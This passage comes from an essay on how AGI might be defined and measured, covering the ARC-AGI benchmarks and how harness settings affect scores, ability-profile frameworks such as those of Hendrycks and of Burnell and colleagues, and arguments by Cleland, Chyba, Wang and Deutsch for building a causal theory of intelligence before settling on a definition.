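In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says that language models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in training data. It claims that no other benchmark showed precisely when the new ability arrived. The Foundation is judging its own test, but the history does suggest that the test detected a change in method and not just an increase in scale.

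The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it. They took about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The 2025 competition winner scored 24%. Commercial systems did better. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per task, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per task.

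The Foundation now believes that training has compromised both versions, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. The private tasks are then much less novel than they look. As evidence, the Foundation points to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning on one task used the number codes that ARC files assign to colours, although the prompt hadn't given the codes or mentioned ARC. This suggests that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

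Even without leaked puzzles, a machine and a person can get the same ARC score without being equally efficient as the formula defines it. Chollet had written that a test like his shouldn't be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. A large language model has learned from a vast amount of text, and nobody has measured how much of it is relevant to coloured-grid puzzles. Human test-takers also bring a lifetime of experience, though probably very little of it with puzzles like these.

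### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration. The other 110, which they keep private for testing, are harder and deliberately different.

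To set the human baseline, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and had ten people try each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. So when ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some untrained people can solve each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. For each level the AI completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more, and an unfinished level earns nothing.

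Counting actions is closer to Chollet's formula than counting solved puzzles, because actions roughly measure experience. He suggested something similar in 2019, when he wrote that a better ARC would count how much feedback a test-taker needed. But the score counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning between them or what the system learned before the test.

At launch the best model on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%.

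### One model, two scores

Those results came from models working without a harness, the software around a model that sets its memory, tools and number of attempts. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that on ARC-AGI-3 a harness can turn the grid into a list of objects, point out what changed after each move, store memories and organise planning, and that the benchmark doesn't prescribe any of this.

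ARC Prize left harnesses out because it concluded that people can put some of their own problem-solving into them, and that the benefit doesn't reliably transfer. Its evidence was a harness that a team at Duke University built around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game that the team hadn't seen, but stayed at 0% on another. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that a harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1%, but this result calls for similar caution because it comes from the 25 public games, which are easier and which anyone designing a harness can study.

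OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described two general features that the official set-up had left off. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available between turns. The other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Neither gives the model any advice about the games.

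ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's two features. ARC Prize tested the model in both harnesses at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons, on games it had withheld from the public.

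| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting with only its notes, and it cost less to run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

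Astra's two scores suit different comparisons, and neither is the true one. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it gives them all the same conditions. The Provider Adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, since human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Its features are also general, so ARC Prize's objection to the Duke harness doesn't apply to the higher score. But if a definition of AGI set a pass mark of, say, 90% without specifying the harness, the same model would pass with one harness and fail with the other. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, which Astra did only in part.

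The comparison with people also depends on which resource one counts. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. But its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's paper had allowed for other kinds of efficiency, including in computation, time and energy. ARC Prize chose to score only actions, and on that measure Astra has passed the human level.

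In a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, and pointed out that it had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to the whole approach on the same grounds, arguing that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

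### Replacing a test once a machine has solved it

ARC Prize is already considering what a new generation of tests should measure. A critic could object that the designers move the target each time a machine reaches it. If no score would ever satisfy them, nobody can use their tests to tell whether AGI has arrived.

The Foundation replies that the tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and that passing them was never meant to show that AGI had been reached. Since the gap changes as AI improves, the tests have to change too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and says the purpose is to identify what is still missing.

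Chollet's 2019 paper mostly supports this. He called ARC a work in progress and denied that general intelligence is something a machine simply has or lacks. He also claimed, more boldly, that a machine with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He warned that this was speculative and might prove "fully incorrect". Models have since done well on ARC-AGI-1, but the Foundation wrote in April 2026 that even the latest ones had limited ability to handle new domains. Either the claim was wrong or, as the Foundation suspects, extensive training let the models get around the test, and replacing the test was reasonable in either case.

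It is also consistent to count failure against a machine without counting success as proof. A system that can learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person, should pass every test that people find easy. Failing one such test would rule a system out, but a system that passed one might still fail others. ARC Prize reasoned this way in 2024, when it took its unclaimed $600,000 grand prize as strong evidence that nobody yet had the solution. The harness results weaken that inference, though. When OpenAI switched on two memory settings, its scores tripled, so part of the earlier failure came from the test conditions, not an inability to learn. A low score therefore rules out AGI only if the system could use its ordinary memory during the test.

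People can check whether the gap is shrinking. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. If designers find it harder and harder to think of tasks that ordinary people manage easily and machines can't, the gap is closing. If a serious search found no such tasks, it would be fair to call the gap closed. The search would have to go well beyond grids and games, because machines could solve all of those puzzles and still lack other skills that people have.

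This way of ending the series works only while the tests remain easy for people. ARC Prize is considering subjects for the next generation including open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. Few of the people it tested in San Francisco could have done either. A machine that failed such a test might still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can. If ARC Prize counted that failure as part of the gap, the complaint about moving the target would be justified.

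## Defining AGI by a profile of abilities

A single score can show that a system failed but not why. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 could have come from poor planning or poor memory, and only a run that preserved its earlier reasoning suggested that memory was the cause. Supporters of capability profiles, which score each ability separately, want to make this kind of diagnosis routine.

The case for a profile of abilities is strongest for systems whose abilities are uneven. Two systems could both average 57%, even if one is mediocre at everything and the other is excellent at mathematics but can't remember yesterday's conversation. They would fail at different jobs and need different improvements, and they could be dangerous in different ways. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) warned that a system might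 acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the system is an AGI would hide that combination.

### Separating performance from generality

Morris and colleagues proposed levels that go slightly beyond a single verdict on whether a system is AGI. They rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The examples below are their 2023 ratings.

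| Level | Standard | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
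| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system's rating is the highest level it meets on most cognitive tasks. These include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional. In September 2023 the best language models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics, so they counted as Emerging AGI. Autonomy has its own scale, because the owner of a very capable system may still choose to use it only as a tool.

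The levels help show when people disagree only about what "AGI" means. Agüera y Arcas's claim that early language models already qualified as AGI fits the Emerging level. Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can fits Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Virtuoso. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says it is still years away may have different levels in mind.

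But applying the levels requires choices that Morris and colleagues left open: which tasks to include, how many a system must master and whether any are compulsory. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on eight tasks out of ten. It is Competent if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues expected the right figure to be very high but probably not 100%, since people aren't consistent across every task either. Their 2023 ratings are now out of date, and they didn't propose a benchmark that could be used to rate a model like Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or their benchmarks, which leaves those decisions tied to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that published the levels.

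Comparing systems with skilled adults also makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. The comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent, and for drafting contracts it would presumably be people who draft contracts. Very few people could match the median practitioner at most skilled tasks, so a Competent AGI would have a broader range than almost anyone.

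The table also has only two columns for generality, so a system that did a third of all cognitive tasks superbly would have no natural place in it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out several levels of generality for AI agents.

### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific about the tasks. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult, and takes its account of such an adult's abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology.

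The theory comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually also good at repeating lists of words, but are only slightly better than average at spotting rhymes. Factor analysis would group the two list tests together, and researchers would infer that both draw on a shared ability. More than a century of such studies has produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as working out a rule from examples at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this hierarchy, at least implicitly.

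Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each 10 points, divided among narrower skills. They illustrate each skill with sample tasks. For common sense, the system has to say what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe, it has to judge whether Mary is likely to realise that the crisps in the can she is buying are mouldy. For long-term memory, it has to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day.

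These samples aren't a fixed test. Anyone can use the best tests available at the time and judge whether a system can do what the description requires. Two testers may therefore reach different scores, but a developer can't get to 100% just by training a model on a published set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
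|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks in two abilities and none in another. Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4. Neither model earned any points for storing new long-term memories, or any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

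OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's profile is no longer a guide to the best AI systems. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for working out unstated rules from feedback, but Astra has since beaten the human baseline at games that depend heavily on this skill. That result alone doesn't show how Astra would score on the other abilities.

### How the weights change the total

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. An employer hiring for office work, for example, might count knowledge, literacy and mathematics for 20% each and divide the remaining 40% equally among the other seven abilities. GPT-5 earned 90% of the marks for knowledge and all of them for literacy and mathematics, so these three would contribute 58 points (18 + 20 + 20). It earned 40% of the marks for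 the other abilities (28 of 70), which would add 16 points. Changing only the weights would therefore raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 74% and GPT-4's from 27% to 41%.

If the weakest ability sets the total instead, GPT-5 gets 0 because it scores 0 on memory storage. This rule fits Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. But GPT-4 would also get 0, so the rule would hide all the progress between the two models, including the drop from four abilities scored at 0 to one. If any weights are allowed, GPT-5's total could be anything from 0% (counting only memory storage) to 100% (counting only mathematics).

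The choice of weights doesn't affect what counts as AGI. A system scores 100% only if it gets full marks for every ability, and it would then score 100% under any weighting or under the weakest-ability rule. The weights do affect claims about distance, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say the total could mislead. A system with 90% overall but nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile as well as the total.

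A profile can also produce a verdict without adding up the scores. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by a system's worst result on that family's tests, and sets a threshold for each family at each level. To reach a level, a system has to meet every threshold for it, so skill in mathematics can't make up for poor memory, but someone still has to choose the thresholds.

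### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, complain that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own framework, also from Google DeepMind, has ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
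- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

A tester first gives a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check them. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, the tester calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives ten percentages, each with a margin of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems.

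They say that a system below the human median on one or more faculties shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, so do most people. If the ten scores were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which improves the odds. But even if the scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. It would be fairer to compare a system's lowest score with people's lowest scores.

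A profile of this kind can also miss unreliability, because a system may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a benchmark of 544 elementary questions that measures whether models answer correctly every time, even when the wording varies slightly. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Most people would say a model that gets this right nine times in ten has the ability, but someone relying on it would also want to know that it sometimes fails.

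Burnell and colleagues had no good tests for several of the faculties they listed, so Google ran a contest on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026). According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, the premise is that existing general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a correct answer may come from either.

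Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. Its co-creator describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one set of games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake" but kept building. In another set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept rechecking the bad ones until about turn 13, when the rules reversed.

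Those failures give a developer more information than a low score would. They also show how hard it is to test one faculty at a time, since the designer attributes Qwen's failure to poor working memory as well as a lack of flexibility. Turn Bench's human baseline was five people, who all found the games trivial, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a large, representative sample. The designer admits that the games don't closely match real work, and that Turn Bench doesn't show whether results would hold if the prompts changed. The contest covered only five of the ten faculties, so even excellent entries for all five couldn't have produced a complete profile of any model.

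### When one ability stands in for another

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, even though chatbots can answer questions about long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues explain this with what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another. Their main example is the context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once. A developer can put a program's entire source code into the window, and the model will answer questions about it. But the model hasn't stored the code, and it can no longer answer once the developer takes the code out. In their scheme, the model is using working memory in place of long-term memory. Similarly, a model can use web search to make up for poor recall.

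They argue that long context windows are inefficient and expensive, and can't cope with tasks that build up days or weeks of experience. A rough calculation supports the point about time. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that rate, a million-token window would fill up in just over six working days. Condensing the older material would make room but lose some of the detail.

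These are good reasons to expect a system that compensates in this way to fail eventually, but not to mark it down where it succeeds. The answer to one of the paper's sample questions for long-term memory is a grocery list, which a person with amnesia could look up in a careful diary. If testers mark only the answers, a model with good notes should get the points too. Withholding them because it used notes would mean marking how it remembers, and the definition would no longer be just about what a system can do.

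Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only what a system does, not how it does it, a distinction they cite from Marr. They regard short-term and long-term memory as mechanisms of the human brain that may not be relevant to AI, so they would test how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate.

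They acknowledge that the intelligence they attribute to a model would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They don't have a general solution, but they say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

It seems best to give a system credit for compensating for a missing ability when the substitute works as well, and to look hard for cases where it doesn't. To test long-term memory, a tester could give the system a lot of unrelated work over several weeks, then ask about something that nobody had marked as important. An employer wouldn't need to care how the system passed that test, but a researcher trying to improve it would, because extending a context window and enabling a model to learn from experience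 are different engineering problems. A profile meant for diagnosis should therefore record how the system did the task as well as whether it succeeded.

### Whether machines divide the way people do

The most serious objection to using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities is that they were identified from differences between people. If everyone has an ability to the same degree, it produces no differences, so factor analysis can't detect it. Nearly everyone has two legs, so the number of legs explains almost none of the variation in how fast people run, but legs are still essential for running. A machine could lack an ability that is missing from the theory because all people share it.

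A machine may also have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. Repeating a list of digits is a useful test of a person's working memory because people who do it well tend to do well at related tasks, but a language model that does it well may not do well at those tasks.

The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 give some support to this objection. Both models got full marks for working memory with text. GPT-5 is much better at handling long documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this improvement appears under reading instead. GPT-4, as they tested it, couldn't process images or sound, so it got none of the 20 points for visual and auditory processing and none of the 8 working memory points, out of 10, that require images or sound. GPT-5's gains on these items make up 12 of the 30 points by which it improved. The apparent progress in three separate human abilities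 may largely come from giving a model new kinds of input and output.

The list doesn't always suit people either. Someone deaf from birth would lose most of the 12 points that depend on hearing, but that wouldn't show they lacked general intelligence. One sample task for visual processing is to generate a short video of somebody typing, which few well-educated adults could do without a camera. Burnell and colleagues class built-in image generation as an ability that AI systems have and people don't, and doubt that a system needs every sense to behave intelligently.

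Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that no model of human cognition has more empirical support than theirs. They aim to define human-level AI, and they accept that their list isn't exhaustive. This defends the list well as a checklist, because a machine that can't form lasting memories lacks something people have, however its other abilities are organised. But they also call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the path to AGI, and their comparison with an engine implies that a weak part limits the whole system. Data about differences between people can't establish these claims about how the parts of a machine depend on one another.

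The objection applies less to Burnell and colleagues. Besides test scores, they draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models, which can reveal processes that everyone shares. They also claim less for their taxonomy, which they call a starting point. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't matter in machines and that machines will have abilities outside the taxonomy. In 2023, Morris and colleagues similarly advised researchers to check whether psychological tests suit computers before including the tests in an AGI benchmark.

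The two lists of ten human abilities also differ from each other. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the marks to speed, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues include attention and metacognition, which the earlier list doesn't count separately. Their ten faculties don't include mathematics or literacy, the two abilities in which GPT-5 got full marks. Choosing which human abilities to list is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

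Researchers could check whether a list of abilities suits machines by running a factor analysis on AI systems' scores, or by testing whether those scores predict how systems perform at real tasks. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* points out that decades of research connect people's test results with professional success, but little comparable evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues also say that this work remains to be done. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks with many steps. If planning scores predict which systems fail at such tasks, planning deserves its place in a machine's profile. Otherwise, a developer would learn very little from a low planning score about what to fix.

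## The case for a causal theory before a definition

A profile of scores can't by itself show what limits a machine. Some critics think the whole search for a definition has the same weakness, because researchers don't know what produces general intelligence and won't find out from a better label or a harder test. The physicist David Deutsch made this argument in "Creative blocks" (2012), an essay for Aeon magazine. He wrote that expecting to build an AGI without understanding in detail how it works is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if ...".

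These critics needn't dispute any test result, because they object to what people infer from the results. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticises a commentary in *Nature* that declared language models to be AGI already because they meet the standard we apply to people. He argues that the word "intelligence" invites readers to infer a humanlike process from results that a machine may have reached by other means.

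### What passing a test can show

Even if any system with general intelligence would pass a test, passing it doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence, because the system could have passed for another reason. A student with a stolen answer sheet also gets full marks. In AI, the usual alternative explanation is a shortcut, a method that works on the test but not on the wider range of problems the test is supposed to represent.

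Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a high IQ test score is better evidence of other abilities in a person than in an AI system. A developer can build or train a system to do well on an IQ test even though it can't do or learn anything else. Chollet made the same argument about chess.

Stipulating that "AGI" means whatever passes a certain test isn't by itself an instance of this mistake, but it gives no reason to expect anything that the test didn't measure. People mostly want to know whether a machine is an AGI because they want to know what it will do outside the test.

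Passing a test can still be evidence of general intelligence without proving it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems have general intelligence, that 95% of those pass a test, and that 5% of the other 900 pass by a shortcut. Then 95 + 45 = 140 systems pass, and 95 of them have general intelligence, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to 68%. If shortcuts work for 60% of the other 900 instead, 540 of them pass, and a pass raises the probability only to 15%.

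A second test helps most if the shortcut to the first doesn't work on it. Suppose the second test has the same pass rates as the first, and having a shortcut to one makes a system no more likely to have a shortcut to the other. About 90 of the generally intelligent systems and two of the others would pass both, so a system that passes both has about a 98% chance of being generally intelligent. But if 90% of the systems with a shortcut to the first test also have one to the second, the second pass only raises that chance from 68% to 69%. A long list of passes is therefore much weaker evidence of general intelligence if the same training data could account for all of them.

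Salvaggio says that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. In the arithmetic above, building a system for the test makes a shortcut more likely, so passing is weaker evidence of intelligence. Passing still isn't evidence against intelligence, so Salvaggio needs a further argument for his stronger claim that language models aren't intelligent.

A weaker form of the critics' point still holds. To judge how strong the evidence from a pass is, a tester has to estimate how likely it is that the system used a shortcut. Newell and his colleagues had little basis for such an estimate in 1958, when nobody had built a strong chess program. A tester can learn something by changing the problems and seeing which systems still pass, but knowing how the systems work would help.

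### Water before chemistry

The best-developed argument for putting theory first comes from the search for life on other planets. In *Defining 'Life'* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba pointed out that scientists' proposed definitions of life kept running into counterexamples. A definition based on metabolism has trouble excluding fire, and one based on thermodynamics has trouble excluding crystals. The definition many researchers prefer, a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, excludes mules, which are plainly alive but can't evolve in this sense because they are sterile.

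Cleland and Chyba thought these failures had a common cause. People can define "bachelor" by examining their own concept because they invented the category. Water is what philosophers call a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature whatever people think about it. Before molecular theory, an investigator could only list water's properties, such as being wet, tasteless and good for quenching thirst. Another substance might have matched that list, and a different investigator might have chosen other properties.

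Molecular theory let chemists identify water as H₂O. That identification covers ice and steam as well as the liquid, and it helps explain how stream water differs from seawater. It began as a testable conjecture, not a decision about what the word "water" should mean. Cleland and Chyba concluded that arguments over the definition of life will continue until biologists have a comparable theory of living systems. In a later chapter, which the University of Colorado Boulder quotes, they wrote that answering "What is life?" requires "not a definition but a general theory of the nature of living systems".

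They also described a case in which scientists had to interpret a test without such a theory. In 1976, the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of microbial metabolism. The head of the biology team later wrote that one experiment's results, on their own, would almost certainly have been accepted as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists came to think that oxidising chemicals in the soil had produced the signal. That negative result is now in question too, because the instrument could apparently have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

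Viking supports the critics' point about passing tests more strongly than it supports waiting for a general theory. The scientists most needed to know how Martian soil behaves without microbes and how sensitive their instrument was. They could have learned both without knowing what all living things have in common. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a model passed a test by a shortcut may need to understand only that model.

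Cleland and Chyba made their argument conditional on life being a natural kind. If it isn't, its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. The same applies to intelligence, which could turn out to be like jade, one of their own examples. Chemical analysis showed that people had been using the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If people and language models do similar things by unrelated mechanisms, a good theory would explain each of them separately and leave the meaning of "AGI" as open as before. Even if intelligence is a natural kind, the "human-level" part of the idea is probably a matter of choice.

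The chemist Benner argues in *Defining life* that theory and definition don't come one after the other, because any definition already depends on a theory that gives it meaning. He infers which theories of life scientists really hold from how they design space missions. A critic writing for the astrobiology site Primordial Scoop replied that the formula H₂O presupposed molecular theory and came after it. That is true of the formula, but people who had only a list of water's properties were also relying on a theory, though a poor one. So someone who defines AGI has probably already taken a view about what matters in intelligence, and it would be better to choose that view deliberately.

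### Wang's principle

Wang recommends doing that. He accepts that many sciences get good definitions only once they mature. But anyone who builds an AI system has to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce, so every project has a working definition of intelligence, whether or not its designers state it.

Wang sorts these definitions by what they copy from people. A designer might copy the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve certain problems, separate functions such as planning and perception, or a general principle that explains all of these. Each choice leads to a different kind of machine. He compares the goals "to fly" and "to fly as a bird". Both are reasonable, but an engineer who confuses them will reject good aircraft because they don't resemble birds.

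He himself proposes defining intelligence by a principle, a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory and processing speed, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment and have deadlines. It can't rely on having a correct procedure for every problem or check every possibility, so it has to use its past experience as a guide and divide its time among the tasks. By this definition, a sorting program that never makes a mistake still has no intelligence, because its ability never changes.

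The principle shaped Wang's own system, NARS. It stores each belief with a measure of the evidence so far, because new experience may contradict the belief. It also prioritizes its tasks and forgets some of what it knows, because it can't work on everything. Someone who started from Legg and Hutter's equation would have had no reason to build in these features, because their ideal agent has unlimited computing power. Wang thinks that assumption removes the problem that intelligence exists to solve.

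But Wang's definition is hard to apply. He judges adaptation by whether the system adjusts sensibly given its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. A tester who sees only the results can't tell whether the adjustment was sensible. Wang also doubts that any fixed set of problems can measure intelligence. And since his definition covers animals and groups as well as people, it doesn't indicate how much adaptation would make a machine an AGI.

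### Deutsch's missing explanation

Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. He thinks we lack an account of how people create explanations. In the abridged version of his essay from the Oxford Martin School (2012), he adopts the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people form theories by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses, rather than by extracting theories from observations. Deutsch concludes that developing AGI is a problem for philosophy, not for computer science or neurophysiology.

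He therefore rejects definitions based on output. A customer who orders a program to convert temperatures can specify the right answer for every input. If the customer instead wants a program that can explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, a list of acceptable explanations would be useless as a specification, because whoever wrote it would already have had to explain dark matter.

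*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out a gap in this argument. A program could generate hypotheses at random and check them against astronomers' data, so nobody would need to know the answer in advance. Another contributor replied that trying every hypothesis would take impossibly long, and that calling creativity "just search" is as unhelpful as calling dark matter "just physics". Both are right, because people can often recognise a good explanation they couldn't have found themselves, but a theory of creativity has to explain how people find one so quickly.

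In Marr's terms, Deutsch also describes what a mind does but leaves out the procedure. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, objects that Popper's method doesn't show which of countless possible hypotheses to consider. Deutsch admitted that clearing away the misconceptions he attacked "will not, by itself, provide the answer".

He did think the answer might be a single idea. He argued that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the information needed must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But a LessWrong contributor pointed out that if an ability needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, knowing only the fourth wouldn't be enough to build it.

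### How four theories have fared

A causal theory should let us predict what a new kind of machine will and won't be able to do. Language models provide only a rough test of such theories, because the theorists rarely stated exact predictions.

Deutsch's theory implied that a machine couldn't learn to create explanations from examples and rewards. He compared the attempt to curing infections by balancing the bodily humours. A summary of one of his talks, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claim "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". To show that people don't simply extrapolate, he recalled that he had seen years beginning with "19" thousands of times and wasn't surprised when they changed to "20". A program trained only on those dates would have predicted another "19". But a program that had also learned arithmetic and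 how calendars work would have predicted the change, and a language model learns from text about all three.

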